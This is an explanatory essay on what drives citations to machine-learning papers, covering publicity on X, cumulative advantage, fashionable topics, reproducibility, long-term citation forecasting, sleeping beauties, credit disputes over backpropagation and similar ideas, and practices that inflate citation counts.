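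## What besides merit brings citations to machine-learning papers?

Reviewers judge a paper as research, while later authors cite it because they need it for their own paper. According to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, held that citations reflect a source's usefulness, not its quality. Useful papers are often good ones, but a paper can also gain citations because of its type, its topic, or the number of people who come across it.

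### Why authors cite

In *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames*, Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2018) sorted 1,969 citations in natural language processing papers by their function in the text.

| What the citation does | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gives background | 1,021 | 52% |
| Names data, methods or tools that the authors used | 365 | 19% |
| Compares or contrasts | 344 | 17% |
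| Explains why the work is needed | 98 | 5% |
| Extends the earlier work | 73 | 4% |
| Suggests future work | 68 | 3% |

Jurgens and colleagues searched for extra examples of the three rarest kinds of citation, so probably fewer than 4% of citations in ordinary papers extend earlier work.

Researchers also cite papers for social reasons. In a survey of 198 people, *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015) found that 60% cited papers for their novel topics, but 46% cited papers because their authors were popular. About a third cited a journal's papers to please its editors, and a quarter wanted to stay on good terms with others in their field. About 11% copied references to papers they had never read from other reference lists, and 10% cited people who reviewed for a journal in which they hoped to publish. Few researchers like to admit such things, so the true figures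 may be higher.

### How many citations mark real influence?

*Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015) classed a citation as important if the citing paper used or extended the earlier work, and as incidental if it only discussed that work or compared results with it. An expert labelled 465 citations from language-processing papers and judged 14.6% of them important. A second expert labelled some of the same citations and agreed 93.9% of the time.

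They also trained software to find the important citations, mainly from how often a paper mentions the earlier work and in which sections. At a setting that caught 90% of the important citations, 65% of those it flagged were important. If 146 of 1,000 citations were important, it would flag about 202, including about 131 of the important ones, and so overcount important citations by 38%. They built the software into a literature search engine, probably Semantic Scholar, since two of them worked at the institute that runs it.

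In research reviewed by Pride and Knoth, human judges rated between 10.3% and 17.9% of citations as influential, according to Lemire (2017), who quotes the review and co-wrote an earlier study of this kind.

Outsiders can only guess what influenced an author. In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 works they had cited. Respondents said that 54% of these works had at most a minor influence on their research choices, such as adding a sentence to the discussion. Only 17.6% had a major influence, shaping a core part of the paper, such as its method, or motivating the whole project. The survey did not cover computer science, but it did cover electrical engineering and telecommunications.

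Teplitskiy and colleagues found that a citation is more likely to mark real influence when the cited paper is famous. They estimate that the chance of major influence is 6.2% if the cited paper has one citation, 15.6% if it has 1,000 and 20.6% if it has 10,000. Authors do cite famous papers for show, but a larger share of citations to obscure papers is made in passing. Raw counts may therefore understate the influence of the best-known papers relative to obscure ones.

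### Methods, datasets, software and surveys

In April 2025 *Nature* ranked the 25 most-cited papers published since 2000 by their median citation count across five databases. The ResNet paper, by Kaiming He and three colleagues then at Microsoft Research Asia, came first. Its count ranged from 103,756 to 254,074 depending on the database, according to Bela, in *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo*.

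Four of the ten most-cited papers of the twenty-first century are on machine learning, as Slashdot's *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century* correctly reports. Scientific American's article on Yoshua Bengio's millionth citation mistakenly puts eight in the top ten, which is the number in the whole list of 25. The table gives those eight, based on the titles in *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (2025), a blog post that also counts a statistics package as AI.

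| Paper | What it offers | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Deep residual learning (ResNet) | Network design | 1 |
| Random forests | Prediction method that combines many decision trees | 6 |
| Attention is all you need (the Transformer) | Network design | 7 |
| ImageNet classification (AlexNet) | Network design | 8 |
| Deep learning | Review | 16 |
| U-Net | Network design for medical images | 11 to 25 |
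| Scikit-learn | Software | 11 to 25 |
| ImageNet | Dataset of labelled images | 11 to 25 |

Every paper in the table gives other researchers something to use or a convenient summary to cite. The papers behind mRNA vaccines, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the detection of gravitational waves are not on *Nature*'s list. Misha Teplitskiy told *Nature* that scientists say they value theory and discoveries as well as methods, "but in practice the methods get cited more".

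A method can draw citations from dozens of fields, while a discovery mostly interests people who study the same question. People who use a ResNet to sort photographs of crops or read X-rays will cite He's ResNet paper. Van Noorden (2025), in *Science's Golden Oldies*, reports that more 2023 papers cited it than any other work, seven years after its publication. It received between 19,826 and 33,339 citations from that year's papers, depending on which of his three databases is used.

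Many of these authors may never have read the paper they cite. The physicist Kieron Burke, who co-wrote the fourth most-referenced work of 2023, doubts that many researchers read the original papers on his method for calculating how electrons interact. They cite them to show which of several competing formulas they used. The second paper on *Nature*'s list, a guide to analysing gene-expression data, was written to give people something to cite, because journal reviewers wouldn't accept references to a technical manual.

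Citations to a dataset are good evidence that it is useful. ImageNet contained no new learning algorithm, but AlexNet became known for its results on the dataset, and many researchers have since trained and tested networks on the same images. A dataset that thousands of people use matters even if it contains no new idea. Its citation count is misleading only if an evaluator takes it as a sign of originality, for instance by ranking a dataset paper against a paper that proves a theorem.

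Citations to reviews are harder to interpret, because some are owed to the work the reviews summarise. Credit for a method can also go to the wrong paper. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the 1997 paper on long short-term memory (an early network design for language), told Van Noorden that some of the most famous AI papers failed to cite the original work. He has a stake in who gets credit, although his own paper was the tenth most-referenced in 2023.

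### Papers that popular accounts share

Thousands of machine-learning papers appear every month, and many researchers rely on social media to choose what to read. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied papers shared on X, formerly Twitter, by two popular accounts, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. They paired each shared paper with an unshared one from the same venue and year, on a similar topic and with a similar number of authors. The paired papers' first and most prominent authors also had similar citation totals and h-indexes.

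| Account | Matched pairs | Median citations, shared papers | Median citations, unshared papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 6,890 | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Komatsuzaki | 955 | 31 | 12 | 2.6 |

The accounts can't have picked papers that already had many citations, because they shared half of the papers within a day of their appearance on arXiv and 95% within a week. But they may have picked papers that would have done well anyway. To check for this, Weissburg and colleagues compared conference review scores for the 939 pairs where they could find them, and saw no significant difference between shared and unshared papers.

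That check is weaker than it looks because review scores poorly predict later citations among accepted papers. Two papers with equal scores can differ greatly in how much other researchers want to use them. Someone with good judgment would share the more interesting one, which would gain more citations even if nobody saw the post.

Weissburg and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect of sharing itself. Before correcting for hidden differences, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half for citations and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The correction made the effects smaller but still positive. However, it used review scores to stand in for hidden differences in quality, so it has the same weakness.

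They conclude that sharing helps the most highly cited papers least, but it probably helps them most in relative terms. If the shared and unshared papers together form the ranking, a gap of 9 points means that 14.5% of shared papers and 5.5% of unshared papers reach the top tenth, a ratio of 2.6. The same calculation for the top half gives 59.5% and 40.5%, a ratio of 1.5.

A randomised trial avoids selection bias because chance decides which papers to promote. Weissburg and colleagues cite two such trials in other fields, from 2016 and 2023, that found no significant effect of tweets on citations. They argue that machine learning is different because its researchers use X much more and the two accounts have far more followers than those in earlier research. Both points are reasonable, but they cite no such trial on machine-learning papers. The ratios in the table are therefore best read as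 upper limits on the effect of publicity.

Publicity doesn't make a paper better, so if two papers are equally good and only one gets a post from AK, any extra citations that result are a bias. Publicity is still useful when it leads people to work they need and would have missed.

### Cumulative advantage

Citations can also bring more citations, a process called cumulative advantage or the Matthew effect. Researchers can't read every relevant paper, and *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes how they use citation counts to find the best ones. They read the highly cited papers first and cite some of them, which raises those papers' counts for the next reader.

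Suppose two equally good papers have one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability proportional to its current count. After 100 more citations, every possible split is equally likely, so about half the time one paper has at least three times as many citations as the other. If each new citation were a coin toss instead, a gap that wide would occur less than one time in a million. Under the proportional rule, luck matters most early on, when counts are low. If both papers start with ten citations, the chance of a threefold gap after 100 more falls below 2%.

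It is hard to tell cumulative advantage from quality, because famous researchers may write better papers. MIT News describes how Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang avoided this problem by studying papers that researchers had published before they became prominent. A paper's content doesn't change when its author wins an honour, so any sudden gain in citations must come from the author's new status. After authors became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, citations of their earlier papers rose 12% above the expected level, according to The Hospitalist's *Researcher status affects paper popularity, study suggests*. Papers from shortly before the award gained most. The 12% gain is small next to the tenfold differences that are common between papers.

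Teplitskiy and colleagues tested whether seeing a paper's citation count changes how people rate its quality. They showed 15% of their respondents each paper's citation count and rank before asking for a rating, and showed the rest neither. Seeing that a paper was in the bottom half for citations lowered its rating by roughly 0.2 standard deviations, while seeing that it was in the top half made no substantial difference. The respondents had already cited these papers, so the effect may be larger on people who are deciding what to read.

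Search engine recommendations may influence citations more than displayed citation counts do. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) used language models to simulate authors who wrote papers and chose references. Hiding citation information reduced the concentration of citations on a few papers, but replacing the search engine's recommendations with random ones reduced it more. Simulated authors may not behave like real ones, though real authors who read only the first page of search results also depend on what the search engine recommends.

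Language models now help authors choose references, and they favour certain papers even without signs of status. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gave eleven models from three companies random sets of 30 papers, drawn from 120 on a single topic, and let them cite at most ten. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. Each model gave 23% to 30% of its citations to the twelve papers it cited most, compared with 15.6% for random choice. The models largely preferred the same papers, so even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess over random choice.

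Eight human experts did 53 of the 120 tasks, and their combined choices were no more concentrated than expected by chance. One person did 41 of those tasks, so this is weak evidence about experts in general. If the result holds, authors who rely on these models will cite the same few papers, and search engines that rank by citations will then rank those papers even higher.

*Beyond Content* (Jie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 17,942 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that authors near the centre of the co-authorship network also received more citations. But adding network position to a model that predicted citations from other information reduced its error by only 2.4% to 4.8%. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar advantage for papers funded by large technology companies. Status is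 only one explanation for these results, because good researchers attract collaborators and large companies can pay for experiments that others can't afford.

Cumulative advantage biases citation counts as a measure of which of two papers is better, but less clearly as a measure of influence. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that authors read highly cited papers more closely and take more from them. A paper that got ahead by luck may therefore end up with a large and real influence, though its rivals might have been as influential with the same start.

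### Fashionable topics

A paper on a popular topic has more potential citers, so it receives more citations than a paper with the same share of a smaller topic's references. Deep learning provides a test of this because the popular topics changed so quickly after AlexNet. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012. For each year up to 2022, the study scored the similarity between the text of a researcher's new and earlier papers from 0 to 100, and ranked the new papers by citations among all papers at the same conference that year.

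Before 2013, keeping to the same subject made almost no difference to a researcher's citation rank. From 2013 on, each additional 10 points of similarity was associated with a drop of about 1.8 percentile points in rank, after allowing for co-authors and the previous year's results. Researchers who kept to their subject published more papers in both periods. The difference in rank is small, and the full statistical model explains only about 3% of the variation. The results also cover only people who went on publishing at these two conferences, so they leave out researchers whose subjects fell so far out of fashion that they stopped getting in.

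Bao and Li also found that researchers with a higher citation rank one year tended to have a lower one the next, which seems to contradict cumulative advantage. They see this as a sign that deep learning redistributed influence. Part of the effect is probably ordinary fluctuation, because their method compares researchers with their own average, and after an unusually good year most people return to a more typical one.

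Researchers who kept working on older methods were cited less partly because deep networks beat those methods at many tasks, so papers about deep networks helped more people. But papers on older methods also lost potential citers, whatever their quality, as researchers moved to deep learning. Citation counts can't separate the two effects, and a researcher who follows citations will tend to join a fashion whether or not it deserves to last.

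### Do reproducible papers get more citations?

In 2021 the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported that papers whose results failed to replicate had more citations than those whose results held up, even though a result that other people can't reproduce is usually worth less. They used three large projects in which teams had repeated published studies in psychology, economics and the social sciences. *Pandora's Box* gives the success rates as 39% in psychology, 61% of 18 studies in economics, and 62% of 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*. The citation gap did not change after the failures became public.

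Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, disputes Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's finding that papers that fail to replicate are cited more. They had used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, but in their data the mean was 438 citations and the variance 504,639. Raff also found 139 papers in the data, although their article mentions 80, and he couldn't work out how they had selected them. He repeated the analysis in six ways, changing the model, the citation database and the fields included. None of the six showed more citations for papers that had failed to replicate. Some showed no clear relationship, and others showed more citations for papers that had replicated.

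He then built a model that treats each field separately and follows citations year by year. With it, he found no relationship between reproducibility and citations in psychology, economics or the social sciences, and a positive one in medicine. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* likewise finds that citations don't predict whether a psychology result will replicate. Citations do seem to fall once a failure becomes known, but only modestly. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that the news reduced their citations by 14% on average.

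Among the machine-learning papers that Raff had tried to reproduce, those he managed to reproduce received citations at a higher rate, and so did those whose authors had released their code. In AI for healthcare, *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) finds that highly cited papers are more likely to follow reproducible practices.

Raff chose many of the papers out of personal interest, and his failure to reproduce a paper doesn't mean that nobody could. The cause may also run the other way, since a famous method tends to attract tutorials and discussion that make it easier to reproduce. Even so, status isn't needed to explain the link between released code and citations, because a researcher who can run a method the same afternoon is more likely to use it, compare against it and cite it. Those extra citations reflect real usefulness, although code that runs can still contain mistakes,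 which anyone who builds on it may inherit.

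## Do citation counts pick out work that lasts?

A paper can earn its citations honestly and still not last, because code that runs today may be useless in ten years. A paper can also go on collecting citations for decades, and it can matter because later research depends on it, whether or not anyone still cites it. Evaluators mostly see early citations and hope they indicate that a paper will keep being cited and that later research will depend on it.

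*Classical Machine Learning* (Ezugwu, Ho and colleagues, 2024) lists highly cited machine-learning papers in Web of Science, with each paper's total citations to the end of 2022 and its citations in 2022 alone.

| Paper | Published | Total | In 2022 | 2022 as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scikit-learn (software) | 2011 | 30,449 | 7,859 | 26% |
| LIBSVM (software) | 2011 | 23,980 | 1,023 | 4% |
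| Dropout (training method) | 2014 | 19,859 | 3,788 | 19% |
| Random forests | 2001 | 15,074 | 4,817 | 32% |
| Cognitive radio | 2005 | 7,672 | 130 | 2% |

The paper on random forests received nearly a third of its citations in 2022, when it was 21 years old. LIBSVM, a package for an older way of sorting data into classes called support vector machines, had the second-highest total, but its 2022 count was about half its yearly average. The paper on cognitive radio ranked ninth by total citations and 97th by citations in 2022.

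Work can still matter when few recent papers cite it. For example, scikit-learn runs LIBSVM's code when a user trains a support vector machine, but that user will probably cite only scikit-learn.

### Fitness, timing and ageing

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed a formula for a paper's whole citation history. They assume that three things drive it. Papers differ in fitness, meaning how strongly other researchers respond to them. Papers also age, as later work absorbs what was new in them. The third is cumulative advantage, by which citations bring more citations. Together these assumptions amount to a rule for how fast a paper gains citations at age t:

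new citations per year = λ × P(t) × (c + m)

Here c is the number of citations so far and λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers. The constant m is the average length of a reference list, which they set at 30, and it gives an uncited paper a chance of its first citation. P(t) is a curve that rises to a peak and then fades slowly. Adding up the citations over time gives the formula:

c(t) = m × (e^(λ Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1)

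Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which climbs from 0 to 1 as the paper ages. The number μ sets how soon the paper catches on, and σ sets how long the attention lasts. When the paper is very old, Φ reaches 1 and only the fitness is left:

lifetime citations = m × (e^λ − 1)

A paper with a fitness of 1 therefore ends up with about 52 citations, however quickly they arrive. In the invented example below, both papers have σ = 1. One has a fitness of 1.5 and catches on after about two years (the value of e^μ), while the other has a fitness of 2.5 but takes about twelve.

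| Years since publication | Quick paper | Slow paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 3 |
| 5 | 73 | 18 |
| 10 | 94 | 57 |
| 30 | 104 | 203 |
| Lifetime | 104 | 335 |

After five years the quick paper has four times as many citations as the other, and it is still well ahead after ten. A hiring committee that compared the two authors at either point would rank them in the wrong order.

A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its papers from the previous two years receive in one year. The impact factor of the biology journal *Cell* fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 a decade later, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* overtook it. But Wang, Song and Barabási estimate that the lifetime citations of a typical *Cell* paper rose from 366 to 573 between 1996 and 2005. The papers were taking about 4 years to catch on instead of 2.4, so more of their citations fell outside the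 two-year window.

Wang, Song and Barabási infer a paper's fitness from its citations and describe it as the community's response to the work. Fitness is therefore not a direct measure of quality. A paper that a popular account promoted, or that suited a fashion, would have high fitness too.

### How good are the forecasts?

To test the formula's forecasts, Wang, Song and Barabási fitted it to the first five years of citations to papers from the 1960s in the *Physical Review* journals, then predicted a range for each paper's citation count 25 years later. The real count fell within that range for 93.5% of the papers. The logistic curve did much worse because it is symmetrical, while a paper's citations usually rise fast and fade slowly.

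A high success rate is easier to reach with wide ranges, and most papers have few citations, so the 93.5% is weak evidence about the papers that evaluators care about most. Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis and got an absurd fitness above 10 for 14.75% of the papers, which implies more than 660,000 lifetime citations each. They found that using a paper's early citations as the forecast worked better than the formula.

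The formula's inventors replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that these errors came from overfitting, in which a formula follows the accidents of a few data points too closely. They say that standard methods prevent overfitting, and that their formula outperforms the simple approach with or without those methods. *Prediction Methods and Applications in the Science of Science* (Hou, Pan and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that avoids the problem and predicts better, and reports that the original is more accurate for papers with few citations than for highly cited ones.

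Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, examined that weakness by following 4,669 papers from the same journals and decade for 50 years. Each paper had at least 10 citations in its first five years. They sorted the papers into four groups by the shape of their citation histories. The 1,686 papers in the fastest group had collected more than half of their citations within two years, while the 374 in the slowest group had collected 7%. The groups had similar citation counts after two years, but the slowest group had the most after 50. A paper in that group had about a 60% chance of being in the top tenth of the whole sample, so 8% of the papers supplied nearly half of the top tenth.

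They fitted the formula to the first ten years of citations and used it to forecast the fiftieth. It beat the other methods they tried for every group except the fastest, where assuming that citations would stop was enough. But its average error for the slowest group was about 40%. Many papers in that group began to gather citations faster about 20 years after publication, and nothing in their first ten years indicated that they would.

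Reia and Fontanari overstate their evidence when they conclude that short-term counts are essentially worthless for evaluation, because the typical paper in their slowest group was already ahead after ten years. Counts at two or five years do fail, and those are the ones committees usually have. However, the sample excludes papers with fewer than 10 citations in their first five years, which would include the most extreme cases of late recognition.

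### Sleeping beauties

Some papers attract almost no attention for decades and then become famous. Van Raan (2004) named these papers in *Sleeping Beauties in science* and called the later paper that rediscovers one its prince. He wanted to check a claim he often heard from scientists under evaluation, that nobody cited their work because it was ahead of its time. He called this the Mendel syndrome, after Gregor Mendel, whose work on plant heredity went unrecognized for 34 years.

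Van Raan searched about 20 million articles for papers that were rarely cited for years and then cited often. Of roughly a million articles from 1988, only 48 averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received more than 20 in the next four. The most extreme case was a 1986 paper on supergravity by the physicist Larry Romans. It had no citations for ten years and then 64 in four, after Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the same phenomenon in string theory. Van Raan estimated that doubling the number of citations required after the quiet period makes such papers about 100 times as rare.

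His count depends on the thresholds he chose for sleep and waking. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the thresholds with a score, the beauty coefficient. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year. For each year up to the peak, they subtract the actual count from the line's value, divide the difference by the actual count (or by 1 if the count is 0), and add up the results. A paper with 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 citations in successive years scores 0, because it follows the line. A paper with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 20 scores 5 + 10 + 15 = 30.

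A study of 22 million papers found no natural gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, whose citations take off only after a long delay. It found a smooth range from slight delays to very long ones. A 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson ranks sixth on the study's list of sleeping beauties. It introduced principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few numbers. The technique is now standard in machine learning, but the paper's citations took off only in 2002. Another example is Eugene Garfield's 1955 paper proposing a citation index for science, which slept for almost 50 years. By 2004, Garfield himself had come to doubt that delayed recognition was common.

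*Are "Sleeping Beauties" to be expected?* raises the possibility that a late awakening is luck and not evidence of a paper's worth. If citations arrive at random, some papers will have a long quiet spell and then a busy one. The growth of science could add to the effect, since 13 of the top 15 papers on Ke and colleagues' list woke between 1994 and 2007. Ke and colleagues tested both ideas by randomly shuffling the citations among physics papers while preserving the order in time and the number of references. The highest score in the shuffled data was 30, while one real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722, a gap too large for luck and growth to produce.

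Their best explanation is that researchers in another field discover the paper. About 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Wang, Song and Barabási acknowledge that their formula can't predict such cases, because early citations contain no information about a field that doesn't exist yet.

### Neural networks that had to wait

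Neural network research also has late successes, though they are less clear-cut than the textbook cases. The 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation was an immediate success, but machine-learning researchers lost interest when support vector machines did better at recognising handwritten digits, as Hinton recalls in a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022). Psychologists kept using the method, which may be one reason Hinton's yearly citations held steady through the 1990s. Backpropagation has long since recovered, while LIBSVM, the best-known software for support vector machines, is now losing citations.

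Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, have a similar history. According to Communications of the ACM, Kunihiko Fukushima proposed the layout, based on research into vision, and Yann LeCun and colleagues added training by backpropagation. The magazine also repeats a joke from the 1990s and 2000s that having "neural networks" in a title lowered a paper's chance of acceptance at NIPS (now NeurIPS). AlexNet, which changed that, is a convolutional network trained with backpropagation.

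The clearest yearly figures are for the 1997 paper on long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed to remember information over long sequences. In an interview with Serious Science, Schmidhuber says that by the end of the 2010s the paper received more citations a year than any other twentieth-century paper in computer science. In 2023, when it was 26 years old, it received between 2,394 and 12,355 citations, according to the three databases that Van Noorden used. The Transformer paper, then six years old, received between 9,395 and 19,348. The LSTM counts differ fivefold between databases, so a single yearly figure is only a rough measure, but even the lowest count is high for a paper of that age.

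### How far back do authors look?

Old work can only keep being cited if authors read or remember it. In *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), Singh, Rungta and colleagues analysed about 71,500 papers on language processing and found that 62% of the works cited were at most five years old and only 17% were more than ten years old. The typical age of references rose from 1990 to 2014 and has fallen since.

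A field's growth explains some of the tendency to cite recent papers. If a field grows quickly, most of its papers are recent, so even authors who chose references at random from all of them would mostly cite recent ones.

| | Up to 5 years old | Over 10 years old |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, field grows 8.8% a year | 34% | 43% |
| Random choice, field grows 20% a year | 60% | 16% |
| Language-processing papers | 62% | 17% |

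Authors in language processing would be neglecting old work badly if their field grew at 8.8% a year, the rate for AI overall, but not at all if it grew at 20%. Few fields grow that fast for long, so these authors probably neglect old work to some extent, though less than the 8.8% rate would imply.

*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) tried to determine whether researchers cite newer work because more is being published or because they neglect older work, using about 240 million papers from 20 fields. References have become more recent in many fields, most of all in language processing, where their average age is 12.8% below its earlier peak, compared with 5.5% in machine learning. The study found that growth in the number of papers didn't directly explain the change. A 12.8% fall is noticeable but too small to call amnesia, and a field that has just replaced most of its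 methods has good reasons to cite newer papers.

Newcomers may also be part of the reason references got younger. Mohammad found that authors' median time publishing in language processing was three years from 2007 to 2015, then dropped to two around the time references started getting younger. In 2018, 44.9% of authors were publishing in the field's main archive for the first time. But that share was about 48% for years before 2004, while references were getting older, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation.

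Deep learning researchers tend to cite recent work, so citation counts are a harsher test of lasting value in this field than in others. AlexNet turned five in 2017, and the 2015 review "Deep learning" turned five in 2020. Growth in Hinton's citations slowed sharply between those dates. If the researchers who cite him favor recent papers as much as language-processing researchers do, we would expect about this much slowdown even for work that everyone still depends on.

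### Prizes after ten years

Test-of-time awards are meant to recognise lasting work directly. NeurIPS usually honours a paper about ten years after it appeared. Its most famous choices are also among the most cited, including AlexNet, which won in 2022, and the paper on generative adversarial networks, one of two winners in 2024. But the committees don't simply pick the most cited papers. The 2019 award went to Lin Xiao's paper on a method for training models on a continuous stream of data, which has only a small fraction of AlexNet's citations.

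These awards match citation counts more closely than best-paper awards do, probably in part because the committees can see how often a paper has been cited. The rest of the difference would mean that expert judgment matches citation counts more closely after a decade, which fits the finding that ten-year counts are more informative than two-year counts.

Ten years is still too short for the work that is slowest to gain recognition. The LSTM paper turned ten in 2007, when few researchers worked on neural networks, so a prize committee would have had little evidence of its importance. A committee would have had to wait about a century to recognize Pearson's paper.

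### Who gets the credit?

Even when an idea lasts, citations may go to the people who made it popular. The 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams is the usual citation for backpropagation, but Paul Werbos had discussed the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis and described its use in neural networks in 1981. In the 2018 interview, Hinton agreed that many people had invented backpropagation independently before 1986.

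Schmidhuber has complained about such cases for years, often ones involving his own work. He argues that the ResNet paper builds on the Highway Network from his group, and that generative adversarial networks repeat an idea he published in the early 1990s. He told Van Noorden that some older papers go unrecognised partly because they described ideas before computers were fast enough to make them work.

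Hinton replied to Schmidhuber in 2020, writing that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that he and his co-authors had failed to cite earlier inventors because they didn't know the history. He does claim to have shown that the method could learn useful internal representations, which made it popular. Goodfellow and his co-authors discuss Schmidhuber's earlier idea in their paper on adversarial networks and explain why they consider theirs different.

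Schmidhuber and Hinton can both be right, because Schmidhuber is asking who had the idea first and Hinton is describing who persuaded others to use it. Citation counts would be a reasonable guide to which paper changed what researchers did in the late 1980s, but they are a poor record of who had an idea first, and using them to decide who invented backpropagation would give the wrong answer.

Credit can also move for worse reasons. Hou and colleagues describe a study in which early citations from influential authors seemed to reduce a paper's later citations. They call this "attention stealing", and it presumably happens because readers find the idea in the influential author's paper and cite that instead.

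### Can software pick the winners early?

Before language models, researchers usually predicted a paper's citations from its early citations or from facts about its authors, journal and topic. Hou and colleagues report that one method that used no early citations sorted papers into two citation classes with 87% accuracy, but into three with only 66%. Another study found that including a paper's length and number of references improved predictions. Neither makes a paper good, so a method can predict citations well without measuring quality.

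Some tests also train the software on data that a real forecaster wouldn't have. *Predicting citation counts based on deep neural network learning techniques* (2018) trained a network on papers from 1980 to 1997 and tested it on papers from 1998 to 2002, with 14 years of citations for each paper. The citation histories of the 1997 papers run to 2011, so someone forecasting a 1998 paper's citations in 2003 could not have had them in full.

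In *From Words to Worth* (2024), Zhao, Xing and colleagues trained language models on more than 12,000 papers to predict a paper's citation score from its title and abstract alone. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is adjusted for topic and age. Their best model scored 0.901 on a measure of how well it ordered the top 20 papers, where 1 is a perfect order. Its average error was 0.216, while guessing 0.5 for every paper would give 0.25 if the true scores were spread evenly. The model may therefore be much better at identifying a few papers likely to be highly cited than at predicting the score of an ordinary paper.

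A language model's training text may also include later articles that praise or cite a paper, in which case its forecast of the paper's success is partly memory. Testing the model only on papers published after its training text ends solves this problem, but such papers are so new that only their early citations are available.

The other difficulty is that a model learns the preferences of the period it trains on. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, found that health-science papers that used deep learning received more citations on average than others, though they combined knowledge from different areas in less novel ways. A model trained on such papers would learn to favour abstracts that mention deep learning. One trained on the literature of 2005 would probably have learned to rate neural network papers lower, including the work that mattered most ten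 years later. Researchers could check this by training a model only on text from before 2005 and comparing its ranking of that year's papers with the citations they received over the next two decades.

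## How are citation counts inflated?

Citation counts are evidence of influence only if authors choose references to suit the paper they are writing. Once committees reward high counts, researchers have a reason to raise them by other means. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, looked for signs of Goodhart's law in records of more than 120 million papers. They found that over the decades papers had become shorter, author and reference lists had grown, and researchers had cited themselves more. These trends fit the law, because shorter papers with more co-authors raise a person's publication count and longer reference lists raise everybody's citations. The same trends would also appear if research had become more collaborative and there was more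 earlier work to cite.

Surveys provide more direct evidence of motives. Fire and Guestrin describe a survey by Fong and Wilhite that received over 12,000 responses from scholars in 18 disciplines. Most respondents disapproved of manipulating metrics, but many felt pressure to take part.

Yoshua Bengio told *Nature* that he pays "as little as possible" attention to his own count. According to Scientific American, he added that "it should not become an objective for researchers to have more citations", because they would then optimise the number instead of doing good science. This advice is easier to follow for a researcher with a million citations than for one who has forty and is applying for jobs.

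### Self-citation and citation by arrangement

The simplest way to gain citations is to cite yourself. Most self-citation is legitimate, because researchers build on their own earlier work, but there is no exact line between this and padding. A researcher who publishes five papers a year and cites ten of their own earlier papers in each gains 50 citations a year.

Groups of authors or journals can also agree to cite one another, an arrangement known as a citation cartel. Paper mills, companies that sell ready-made or fake articles, do this on a large scale. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes an analysis of 416 papers retracted in 2022. Over 90% came from three Chinese mills, and more than 40% of those cited one another.

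Reviewers and editors can ask for citations to their own work or their own journal, and an author who wants a paper accepted has little reason to refuse. Such requests are hard to police because a reviewer who points out a missing reference may be right.

Citations can be added without an author's knowledge. LLRX's *When scientific citations go rogue* (2024), written by members of the team that found the practice, describes "sneaked references", which appear in an article's metadata but not in the article itself. A database that relies on publishers' records, as OpenAlex partly does, can count them, though software that reads the article's own reference list would not find them.

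### Citations for sale

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, in *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024; journal version *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*, 2025), tested whether somebody could buy citations. They first emailed over 30,000 faculty members at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities to ask how they judge candidates for jobs and promotion. Most of the 574 who replied consider citation counts, and over 60% of those take the counts mainly from Google Scholar. The response rate was under 2%, so the answers may overrepresent people who care about citations.

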